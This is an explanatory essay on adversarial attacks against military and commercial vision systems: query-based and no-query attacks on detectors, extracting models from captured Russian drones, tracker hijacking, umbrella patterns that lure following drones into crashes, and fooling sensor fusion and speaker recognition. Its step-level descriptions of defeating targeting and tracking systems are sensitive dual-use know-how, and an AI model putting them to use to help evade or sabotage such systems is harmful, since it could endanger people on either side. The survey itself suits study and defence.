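A soldier who doesn't have the enemy model's weights could still fool it if he could submit images and see the results. Most published black-box attacks work this way and often need hundreds or thousands of queries, according to Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*. An army under an enemy drone can't submit images to the drone's model. It can try to learn from its own losses or use an attack that needs no queries. If it captures a drone, it may be able to run the model itself.

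### How queries replace the gradient

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers its confidence, and one who doesn't can find out by querying the model. The four-pixel model described earlier outputs a confidence of 0.62 that the original image shows a vehicle. Suppose an attacker without the weights submits that image and four copies, each with a different pixel brightened by 0.1, and the copies score 0.67, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.57. Brightening pixels 1 and 3 raised the confidence, so he darkens those two and brightens the others. The fast gradient sign method makes the same change using the weights, and he found it with only five queries.

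Larger images take more queries. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so estimating its gradient one value at a time takes 3,073 queries. A multi-step attack such as PGD needs a new estimate at every step. Attackers use fewer queries by changing many values at once, which gives a rougher estimate.

Some systems return only a label. The attacker can then blend the original picture with one the model already gets wrong, varying the proportions to find where the label flips. If each query halves the range where that point can lie, ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its initial size. The attacker then searches along the boundary between labels for a mislabelled picture closer to the original, which takes many more queries.

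Li, Guo and Chen (2020) point out in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* that all query attacks need many timely responses from the target model. Those responses also have to depend almost entirely on the image.

### What a strike reveals

The driver of a truck painted with an adversarial pattern finds out only whether a drone hits him. If none does, the pattern may have fooled a detector, or there may have been no drone on that road. Success is especially hard to observe because a drone that overlooks the truck flies on. A miss could be due to the pattern, jamming, wind or a pilot's mistake. If a surveillance system finds the truck, the strike may come hours later from a different weapon, and the driver can't tell which image gave him away.

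A calculation with invented figures shows how little one outcome reveals. Suppose drones strike 10% of a unit's supply runs, and a pattern that works would halve this to 5%. The unit paints a truck and thinks it equally likely that its pattern works or does nothing. After one run without a strike, the chance that the pattern works is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.514

| What happens to the painted truck | Chance that the pattern works |
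|---|---|
| No runs yet | 50% |
| One run, no strike | 51% |
| Ten runs, no strike | 63% |
| Twenty runs, no strike | 75% |
| One run, one strike | 33% |

Even twenty safe runs are weak evidence, since a truck with a useless pattern would complete all twenty safely about one time in eight. A strike is more informative, but strikes are rare and the unit may lose the truck.

To tell a 5% strike rate from a 10% one by the usual statistical standards, the unit would need about 435 runs with the pattern and 435 without. With forty trucks, half of them painted, each making one run a day, that would take about three weeks and give a yes-or-no answer about one pattern. A query attack may need a thousand answers to compute a single pattern.

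Larger effects show up sooner. If the pattern prevented every strike, thirty safe runs would be fairly convincing, because a truck with a useless pattern would complete that many safely only 4% of the time. The unit would also learn faster if it could count drone attacks instead of supply runs. If drones hit 80% of the unpainted trucks they attacked and 40% of the painted ones, about 23 attacks on each group would be enough to show the difference. But the unit would have to notice the drones that passed a painted truck without attacking, which it is least likely to see.

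Changes by the enemy can also distort the comparison. CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. If the enemy introduced it just as the unit painted all its trucks, the strike rate might rise from 10% to 15%, even though the pattern had halved what would otherwise have been 30%. Painting only half the trucks and sending painted and unpainted trucks down the same roads would avoid this error. An army could use its losses to abandon a very bad design or keep a very good one, but not to optimise a pattern pixel by pixel.

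### Attacks that need no queries

Li and colleagues studied a "no-box" attacker, who can't query the model and has neither the model nor its training data. The attacker has only about twenty labelled pictures of two kinds of object. This is a modest requirement for a soldier, who can photograph his own trucks.

An ordinary classifier trained on twenty pictures memorises them and makes a poor substitute for the target model. Li and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and builds a picture from it. They chose one picture from each of two kinds and trained the network to output that picture whenever it received any picture of the same kind. The network has to learn what distinguishes the two kinds to do this.

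They then changed each value in the test images by up to 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and tried the results on eight public classifiers:

| Substitute used to compute the attack | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 pictures | 81.29% |
| Autoencoder, 20 pictures | 31.26% |
| Public classifier, 1.2 million pictures | 36.26% |

The third substitute had learned from the same pictures as the targets, yet the autoencoder did slightly better. All three attacks had the same limit on how much they could change each value, so the size of the changes probably doesn't explain the difference, though it may have in Mao and colleagues' trial of commercial services. Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that recognises celebrities, using ten photographs for each substitute. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, or to 33.67% when the limit on changes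 was 0.08.

Two years later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described an attack that needed neither the substitute nor the pictures in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, and reported an average success rate of 98.13% against ten well-known classifiers. If a pattern like theirs also worked in paint, keeping a model secret would hardly protect it. But both teams altered digital images, and Li and colleagues trained a separate substitute for each image, whereas a soldier needs one pattern that works in every image the drone takes.

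Cai and colleagues tested the more relevant case of object detectors. Their attacker tries to make a detector give an object a particular wrong label, without any feedback. The target also has a defence that flags a possible attack if two labels in a scene never appeared together in the training data. If the attacker makes the detector label a pedestrian crossing as a boat, the defence flags the combination of a boat and the stop sign next to it. The attacker therefore alters the sign as well, so that the detector labels it "water".

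The attacker chooses these labels from two tables he prepares in advance. One lists which objects appear together, and the other lists how often his method can make his own detector mistake each kind of object for each other kind. Cai and colleagues computed attacks on a public detector, Faster R-CNN, for 500 photographs and tried them on three other detectors. For comparison, they let an attacker without the second table check up to five times whether he had succeeded and change his plan.

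| Largest change, in brightness steps | Success on the attacker's own detector | Success on the three others, no queries | Success on the three others, five queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 23–28% | 36–46% |
| 20 | 88.2% | 44–53% | 57–65% |
| 50 | 92.6% | 51–62% | 62–75% |

At the smallest limit, the attack kept little more than a third of its success when moved to an unfamiliar detector. RAND's black-box attack on a small classifier kept 85% of its effect, but any wrong label counted as a success there. Hiding a truck may also be easier than making a detector give it a specific wrong label. Even a little feedback is valuable, since five yes-or-no answers added at least ten percentage points at every limit (last column).

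The test conditions still favored the attacker. All four detectors were trained on the same public photographs and came from the same software library. Cai and colleagues assumed that attacker and target have the same kind of data and the same idea of which objects belong together, and they acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. The attacker also controlled every pixel. When the attacker used Libra R-CNN as the substitute detector, success on RetinaNet was only 14.8% at the smallest limit, so the choice of substitute mattered here too.

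### What a captured drone provides

Capturing a drone can give an army much of the information these attackers lacked. Even if the drone is badly damaged, the army may be able to identify its camera and lens, and then calculate how many pixels a pattern will fill at a given distance, which the soldier in the earlier examples had to guess. The drone's files may also list the objects its detector looks for, from which the army can learn what to disguise and which decoys might attract a strike.

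A working computer is even more useful, because engineers can run as many pictures through it as they like. At an assumed ten pictures a second, they could make a thousand queries in less than two minutes without alerting the enemy. They could also point the drone's own camera at a painted truck, which would test the printing, the light and the lens along with the model. Even if the computer outputs only whether it has found a target, they could use the label-based search. The same tests would show whether a net already defeats the detector, in which case the army may not need a pattern.

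If engineers can also read the weights, they can compute the gradient exactly. RAND's experiment suggests that this adds little, since the black-box attack was almost as effective as the white-box one. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that it could add much more against a detector, since their success rate at the smallest limit was more than 40 points higher on the known detector than on the unfamiliar ones.

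Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf at TNO tested a white-box attack on a military vehicle detector in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They retrained a public YOLOv3 detector on footage of vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2 troop carrier, filmed from 1,000 metres and more. They then computed one faint overlay for the whole picture, designed to make the detector find nothing. It changed no pixel value by more than 8 of 255 steps. An overlay computed only on footage from 1,500 metres reduced mean average precision at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. One computed on two vehicles did the same for the other seven.

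The soldier also needs a pattern that works for vehicles and distances he hasn't tried, and this result suggests that a model can have a weakness that general. But he can't exploit it in the same way, because adding an overlay requires access to the camera or its video stream, and capturing one drone doesn't give him access to the video in the next. He would need a painted pattern with the same effect, and the TNO experiment doesn't show whether one exists.

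### What Ukraine found in Russian drones

The Russian V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and then dives into it. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency published an examination of its parts in June 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) quotes the agency's description of a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for running AI models. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone also has a 128-gigabyte drive with stored imagery. The agency suggested that the drone navigates by comparing this imagery with its camera's view.

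These findings show that the V2U can run a detector, but not which detector it runs or how well it works. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* gives reasons to believe that the drone chooses its own targets. Ukrainian analysts found no parts for an operator's control link, the onboard computer was powerful enough to do so, and the drones behaved in combat as if they were selecting targets and coordinating as a group. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that choosing targets this way would require well-trained models. As far as is publicly known, Ukraine has not recovered the V2U's weights or tested patterns on its computer.

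Finding the same module in other weapons reveals even less about a model. Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed attack drone, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* describes only potential AI capabilities. The agency identified another in a new cruise missile and said the part "may indicate" the use of AI, according to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*.

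A strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 produced better evidence. A Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station, hit a neighbouring building and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that the drone's Jetson computer was unencrypted. Experts could examine its terrain images and code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reported that the recognition code was still readable.

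Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that, from the hardware alone, a drone without a control antenna might just be flying a programmed route. But according to the experts it cites, the code showed that the system had learned to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. The newspaper also quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, as saying that the system had been trained in virtual reality. If he is right, an opponent might be able to generate similar training images and build a better substitute model, even without the weights.

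Nvidia confirmed that the modules in photographs of recovered drones were its products, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Reading a program's list of targets also doesn't show that anyone recovered usable weights. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators ran the model or computed an adversarial pattern against it.

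Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This is an example of the unusual appearance described earlier, and it requires knowing what the drone looks for but not the model's weights. No published evidence shows whether it works or whether the idea came from the captured code.

### Encryption, damage and newer software

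Van Lier and colleagues name reverse engineering of captured hardware as one way to get a model's weights. They consider white-box attacks on military systems potentially severe but unlikely overall, because such systems have encryption, access controls and physical protection. The Zaporizhzhia modules show that an army can put a weapon into combat without encryption. Russia was apparently still testing the system, so later versions may have better protection.

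Encryption protects the weights better than it prevents queries. If a drone unlocks its model automatically at startup, an engineer who gets it running may be able to submit images without reading the weights. To prevent this, the maker can require a key from the operator at launch or have the drone erase its model after a crash. Either safeguard can also malfunction and disable the drone while its own side is using it.

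Damage to captured drones is a limited obstacle, because an army needs only one good copy of the model if every drone of that version carries the same one. A strike drone that works destroys itself, so the enemy mostly recovers ones that failed. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* describes two guidance systems whose Jetson parts were damaged but recognisable, but Meduza reports that some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukraine reportedly launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. If one in a hundred came down intact, Russia could have recovered a hundred.

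Software updates make it harder to use a captured model to attack the systems still in service. CSIS says that recognition models need constant updates with new battlefield data as the enemy changes how it evades them, so a captured model may be out of date by the time engineers have designed a pattern to fool it. An army that knows it has lost a drone can also replace the model, as in RAND's test of models held in reserve. Zhang and colleagues note that changing the model turns the white-box attack back into a weaker black-box one.

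The captured model could still be an unusually good substitute for its successor. Developers who update a detector usually keep its design and much of its training data, and in RAND's experiment an attacker who had the design and training data did almost as well as one who had the weights. This advantage would shrink if the new version used a different backbone or, like RAND's reserve models, separate training data. An attacker must also know which drones carry the model. Tom's Hardware counts four families of Russian weapons with a Jetson Orin, but the same computer can run different software.

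Capture therefore weakens the sceptic's third premise most for cheap drones that carry their own detector and fly in large numbers. It helps much less in hiding from satellites, because a model that labels satellite images on a distant server never enters enemy territory. An attacker would need a spy or a break-in to get that model, or would have to use a substitute.

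## Fooling one model versus fooling the whole system

Suppose an army captures a drone, copies its detector and paints a truck in a pattern that usually makes the detector miss it. The sceptic's fourth premise is that a military system doesn't act on one output of one model, so the enemy may still find the truck. The detector is one stage in a perception pipeline, the chain from sensors through models, tracking and fusion to the operator or weapon. Later stages filter out many of the detector's errors, but they can also make an error last longer.

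The table uses the example of a truck filmed by a surveillance drone. The detector misses the truck in one frame of the video and finds it in all the others.

| Stage | Task | Effect of the single miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records perhaps 30 frames a second | The miss lasts a thirtieth of a second |
| Detector | Draws boxes in each frame separately | The truck has no box in that frame |
| Tracker | Links boxes in successive frames into a path | Almost none, because the tracker estimates the truck's position from its path so far |
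| Sensor fusion | Combines the path with evidence from other sensors | None, because the path is unbroken |
| Operator | Looks at the marked objects | At most a flicker on the screen |
| Weapon | Steers towards the truck's estimated position | None |

A false detection that appears in only one video frame usually has no effect, because most trackers ignore objects that appear so briefly. A single error matters much more in a satellite photograph, which has no neighbouring frames. If the detector misses a truck in the photograph, the later stages get no information about it from that satellite until its next pass.

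### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues used the number of frames in a video to argue that a pattern can't hide a moving vehicle. They assumed an attack that succeeds in 99% of frames, which is far better than any printed pattern has done from the air. It still fails in one frame out of 100, and at 30 frames a second, 100 frames last

100 / 30 = 3.3 seconds

The detector would therefore identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they considered often enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to follow it accurately.

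They say in a note that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors. But successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so if the detector misses a truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose instead that errors last in blocks of 3 seconds, and that the pattern works throughout 99 of every 100 blocks and fails throughout the other. The average wait is then 100 × 3, or about 300 seconds.

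| | Independent errors | Errors in 3-second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames in which the detector finds the truck | 1% | 1% |
| Average time between detections | 3.3 seconds | About 300 seconds |
| Chance that it never finds the truck in 9 seconds | 7% | 97% |
| Chance that it never finds the truck in a minute | Almost zero | 82% |

The 3-second block is only an illustration, but errors do cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from different distances for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* One of their patterns made the detector YOLOv5 miss the sign in 99.7% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in none at 5 to 10 metres. YOLOv5 found an ordinary sign in 89.4% of frames at the longer distance and 100% at the shorter one. A drone flying towards a truck would soon leave the range in which such a pattern works, while one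 circling at a constant height might stay in that range for minutes or never enter it.

### How a tracker opens and closes a path

Whether a rare detection reveals the truck depends on the tracker's rules. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design in self-driving software. In each frame, the tracker uses every known object's last position and speed to predict where it should be now. It then matches these predictions with the detector's new boxes, mainly by overlap, and corrects its estimates. To limit errors, the tracker starts a new path only after the detector has found an object in several frames in a row, and deletes a path only after a much longer run of misses. For video at 30 frames a second, the recommended thresholds are 6 and 60 frames.

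Under these rules, the isolated detections in RAND's calculation would not start a path. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a detection, the chance of six in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. RAND's clever algorithm would have to link single boxes 3.3 seconds apart, and a truck at 50 km/h travels about 46 metres in that time. This is feasible if the detector almost never draws false boxes. If it draws one per 100 frames, half of the isolated boxes will be wrong. When detections cluster, they occur less often but are more useful to the enemy, because a 3-second block contains 90 in a row, more than enough to start a path.

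Hiding a vehicle that the tracker already follows is harder. Jia and colleagues argue that an attack on the detector has to succeed in more than 98% of frames, because one that fails once in every 60 frames never produces a gap long enough for the tracker to delete the vehicle's path. This assumes that the failures are evenly spaced. If they were independent, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames would make the detector miss the vehicle in 60 frames in a row about every three minutes. If the attack succeeded or failed in 3-second blocks, one successful block would be enough to delete the path.

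They also found that an attack they call tracker hijacking can deceive the tracker with far fewer altered frames. The attacker removes the correct box and makes the detector draw another slightly to one side. As a simplified example of why this works, suppose a car is 40 pixels wide and stays at position 100 in the image, and the tracker matches two boxes if their shared area is at least 30% of their combined area.

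1. In the altered frame, the detector draws the box at 115 instead of 100. The two boxes share 45% of their combined area, so the tracker accepts the new one and infers that the car is moving right at 15 pixels a frame.
2. In the next frame, the attack has stopped and the detector correctly draws the box at 100. But the tracker now expects the car at 130, and these boxes share only 14% of their combined area. The tracker rejects the match.
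3. The false path continues to the right for up to 60 frames, or 2 seconds. The real car has no path until the detector has found it in six frames in a row, which takes a fifth of a second.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips of road traffic, using the detector YOLOv3. It needed two to three consecutive frames on average and succeeded nearly every time with three. An ordinary attack that only hid objects from the detector succeeded at most about 25% of the time when it lasted fewer than 60 frames.

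The attack would be difficult to use on a battlefield. The researchers altered recorded video, chose clips that suited their two scenarios and computed the position of the false box from the tracker's current state. A pattern painted on a truck can't appear for just three frames at the right moment. Hiding for a fifth of a second would also do little for the driver, although a 2-second false path might divert a drone just before impact. Later work still tests trackers on recordings. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports better results against pedestrian trackers than attacks on detection achieve, and *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) makes small pixel changes to benchmark video to mislead trackers made for drones.

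### From missed frames to missed stop signs

The best comparison between fooling a detector and fooling the system around it comes from research on self-driving cars. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs using five published attacks that hide the signs from detectors, and measured how often the detectors missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a route planner and controls, and deleted its detections of the sign at the measured rates. The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car still stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

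The patterns failed to hide the sign while the car still had room to brake, which takes about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour. With one pattern, the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake.

Frame counts can be misleading. The most effective attack made the older detector YOLOv2 miss the sign in 71% of frames, but YOLOv2 would miss a sign without any pattern in 66% of them. This is because the average includes all distances up to 45 metres, and YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres.

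The researchers then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. A car approaching at a steady speed spends more frames far from the sign, where it looks small, than close to it. The number of frames in which the sign appears s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 50 pixels is four times as common as one of 100. Earlier attackers had weighted all sizes equally, but the researchers weighted each size by how often it occurs and excluded distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. The average success per frame rose only from 55% to 74%, but the car now drove past the stop line in about 70% of runs.

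A soldier could use the same idea. His pattern needs to work only between the distance at which a drone could first recognise the truck and the distance at which the drone can no longer turn towards it. He has to know a good deal about the drone to choose that range.

The original attacks sometimes made the whole system fail. With different tracker settings and braking strengths, one of them made the car run the stop sign in 18% of trials on average. A T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of trials, even without the redesign. The simulation may also understate the danger, because it deleted each frame's detection at random within a distance range. Like RAND's calculation, this spreads out errors that might affect many frames in a row on a real road.

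### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on the finished sign-recognition systems in four recent car models. They printed stop signs and speed-limit signs with patterns from three earlier papers, computed on two public detectors, and drove the cars past them on the roof of a car park. They had no access to the cars' software. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the earlier papers' own tests of transferring the attacks to other models.

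The researchers attribute part of the gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work on every stretch of road from which the detector could register it. To create a false sign, it has to work on only one. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates on m stretches, the chances are

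hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% success rate on each, hiding works 3% of the time because it must succeed on every stretch, while a false sign works 97% of the time because it needs only one success. These figures assume that the result on each stretch is independent of the others. If a pattern that works on one stretch works on all of them, both chances are 50%.

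The researchers also applied the formulas to success rates they had measured on six public detectors. One team's attacks, transferred to these detectors, would hide a real sign 12.4% of the time but create a false one 64.2% of the time. A military system that keeps every detected vehicle on a map until someone removes it would have a similar bias, because a decoy would need to fool it only once, while a truck would have to escape detection on every flight over it.

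Memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks, though. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, which had the memory. The only car without it recognised the stop sign every time. The cars' unfamiliar models may have protected them more than their memory did. At 5 miles an hour, the cars also had far more time to detect each sign than they would in traffic. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. The two papers suggest that patterns can defeat a finished product, but that success against one product is weak evidence that they would defeat another.

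### Luring a drone with an umbrella

A drone's own movements can enlarge its tracker's error. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. These drones use a single-object tracker, which works much like the target lock on strike drones.

The drone judges distance by the size of the tracker's box. If the box shrinks, the drone assumes that the person is walking away and flies closer until the box is back to its original size. The attacker opens an umbrella with a pattern that makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone then settles at about

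new distance = old distance × width of the false box / width of the correct box

If the false box is half as wide, a drone 12 metres away moves in to 6 metres. Some of the patterns repeat the effect at smaller and smaller scales, so the box shrinks again as the camera gets closer.

In the first physical test, the researchers knew everything about the four trackers they attacked. For safety, they carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box regained its original size. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some trials started closer than that. Only the patterns with the repeated design brought it within half a metre, and they did so every time.

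They then flew three commercial drones ten times each without knowing how their software worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, with no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% of flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% of flights |

These are among the best published results against finished products, and they involve the drone's whole control system as well as its tracker. However, only one of the umbrellas worked, and its pattern looked like a small standing person. In a test on recorded video, patterns of this simpler type did no better on average than a plain photograph of the target printed on the umbrella (33.9% against 36.0%). Xie and colleagues did not report testing an umbrella with a photograph in the commercial flights, so the successful umbrella may have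 worked mainly as a decoy, and the optimisation may have contributed less to the crashes than it seems.

Their experiments also show that attackers can target a check on the tracker's behaviour over time. One published defence raises an alarm when a box moves or changes size in a way that doesn't fit a pedestrian. It caught 60.7% of the first attacks but only 2.8% after the researchers optimised their patterns to produce plausible boxes.

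The attack would not protect a truck from a strike drone, which is meant to get closer anyway. It might bring a small surveillance drone within reach of a net or a shotgun, but the researchers designed it for distances under 20 metres and thought it could perhaps work at 30 or 40. The work also shows that testing a model on recorded video can underestimate an attack. In a recording, a bounding box that is too small remains a minor error, but a flying drone reacts to it, which makes the next error worse.

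### Camera, radar and radio

An army can also look for the truck with more than one kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues imagined a search for a valuable enemy object using cameras, imaging radar and radio intercepts. A printed pattern changes what the camera records, but radar responds to shape and material, and an intercept picks up the crew's transmissions. Zhang's group concluded that a system with several sensors would probably defeat adversarial attacks, which they described as limited to one type of sensor. At least one published attack is aimed at two types, however. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Cao and others, *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, on physical attacks against self-driving software that combines a camera with a laser scanner.

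An attacker can also use a separate method against each sensor. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues put corner reflectors on vehicles and reduced a radar model's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. But the reflectors' bright spots are conspicuous, and the researchers expected that an army would send a camera to look. The methods all have to work at the same time, and one that obviously disturbs a sensor may lead the defender to check with another.

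How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the evidence. Suppose the camera detects a truck 90% of the time, the radar 70% and the intercepts 50%, each falsely reports a truck at 5% of empty places, and their errors are independent. Now suppose a painted pattern reduces the camera's detection rate to zero.

| Rule for reporting a truck | Detected without the pattern | Detected with the pattern | False reports at empty places |
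|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 98.5% | 85% | 14% |
| At least two must agree | 80% | 35% | 0.7% |

If one sensor is enough to report a target, the pattern barely helps the truck, but the army has to check many empty places. A majority vote removes nearly all of the false reports but lets an attacker more than halve the detection rate by fooling one sensor. The figures are invented, but every army that combines sensors has to choose between more false reports and more missed targets.

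Zhang and colleagues themselves warned against relying on a simple vote, citing a fatal accident in which nobody was trying to deceive the sensors. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the official investigation, the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact, although the road was adequately lit. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. A scene that is unusual for one model can be unusual for the others, which makes their errors less independent than the calculation above assumes.

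Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object and deleted the record of her movements. This happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. The software also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Without a record of her path, the car couldn't predict that she would cross in front of it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that this version would have avoided the collision.

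Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar design for military systems. The software should keep a running list of objects and match every new detection to it, regardless of label, instead of taking a new vote each time. Without such a list, an attacker might be able to erase the truck's path without hiding the truck, by using a pattern that makes its label alternate between "truck" and "building".

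Fusion also needs several sensors observing the same place at about the same time. It suits a long search for an important target, the case RAND studied, but a small strike drone may carry only a camera. For single-camera imagery, Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each picture and running separate models on the different sizes, because a pattern is unlikely to fool all of them. A person can check the picture when the models disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but the models would all use the same view of the truck, so their errors would probably be more alike than those of a camera and a radar.

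### What the operator gets to see

A person who looks at a painted truck will usually recognise it, but in Zhang and colleagues' scenario people review only the objects that the software has flagged. The researchers concede that attacks that hide objects are hard for an army to notice, because they leave nothing for people to review. They advise having staff watch the models for patterns of failure.

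Random checks of unmarked images would help, but they take many people. At the workload that the Maxar executive described, reviewing 1% of one day's pictures would occupy about 310 analysts for a day. If a hidden truck appeared in 50 of the pictures, the chance that at least one of them was in the sample would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

The analyst would still have to spot the truck without a box marking it. Such checks are more useful for discovering that a pattern is in use than for finding each truck. One confirmed miss could lead the army to search other images for the same pattern.

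The pilot of an FPV drone is a better safeguard, because he watches the video and can spot a truck that the software missed or reselect one that the tracker lost. Xie and colleagues chose to lure drones closer partly because an operator can quickly undo an attack that only breaks the lock. A pattern that fools the software therefore does little to protect the truck's driver as long as the pilot has a clear picture and enough time.

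The pilot loses this role when jamming cuts the link and the drone steers itself. If he has already marked the truck, a pattern designed to prevent detection may not protect it, because the tracker can follow the truck without recognising it. But a drone sent to hunt along a road, as some Hornets reportedly are, has to choose its own target once it loses contact. Nobody can then point out a painted truck that its detector misses in every frame, or call it off if it dives at a decoy.

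## The cost of adversarial patterns against smoke, nets, jamming and decoys

An adversarial pattern on a truck would probably work best against a drone that searches a road for targets without its pilot. But the driver could also take a road covered by nets, ask for smoke or a jammer, or rely on inflatable decoy trucks to draw the drone away. The sceptic's fifth premise is that these cheaper measures protect the truck just as well. Testing that premise requires prices and results for these measures and for adversarial patterns, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers seldom put a price on adversarial attacks. The war in Ukraine has produced more figures for the cheaper measures, most of them from the armies and officials who use them.

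| Measure | What it stops | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net over a road | Small drones, however they steer | Months, with daily repairs | Fire, repeated hits, snow, traffic, heavy drones |
| Cage or net on a vehicle | Small drones | Through several hits | A much larger drone |
| Smoke | Cameras that can't see through it | Until the wind disperses it | It blinds both sides and marks the spot |
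| Jamming | Drones that a pilot steers by radio | While the jammer is on | Fibre-optic cable, self-steering |
| Decoy | Nothing, but it attracts weapons | Until a weapon hits it | Wrong shape, heat, radar signature or place |
| Adversarial pattern | Detectors that share the weakness it exploits | Until the defender adapts | A person looks, or the pattern doesn't transfer |

### A direct comparison on recorded voices

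Zhang and colleagues compared a computed attack with crude ones on the same task, though the task was recognising voices. They imagined an enemy recording a soldier's radio messages and using software to identify the speaker. A public model identified the speakers of Mandarin voice clips with 82% average accuracy. The researchers then altered the clips in four ways.

| Change to the recording | Accuracy |
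|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording measures the sound wave. Reducing it by just 10% lowered the model's accuracy by 50 percentage points, although people couldn't hear the difference. This crude change was free and did about four times as much damage as the computed one, which lowered accuracy by 12 points.

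The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the computed attack was tested on a kind of model it wasn't designed to fool. The attack, known as Carlini-Wagner after its inventors, adds faint noise that makes transcription software write down a phrase of the attacker's choice. Zhang and colleagues used it to turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward", then tested the altered clips on a model that identifies speakers. The 12-point fall is therefore a side effect. They describe the test as the best case for the attacker because he could feed the altered files straight into the software, but he had not computed the noise on the model they measured.

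They considered FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that needs only queries, much more promising. Its inventors reported success rates of 34–68% when they transferred it to other models and 70–100% when they played the sound aloud, though such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

The Carlini-Wagner attack failed in the field when the researchers sent clips over a small radio, because static ruined the automatic transcription of altered and unaltered clips alike. A soldier's poor radio signal may therefore be enough to prevent transcription without an attack.

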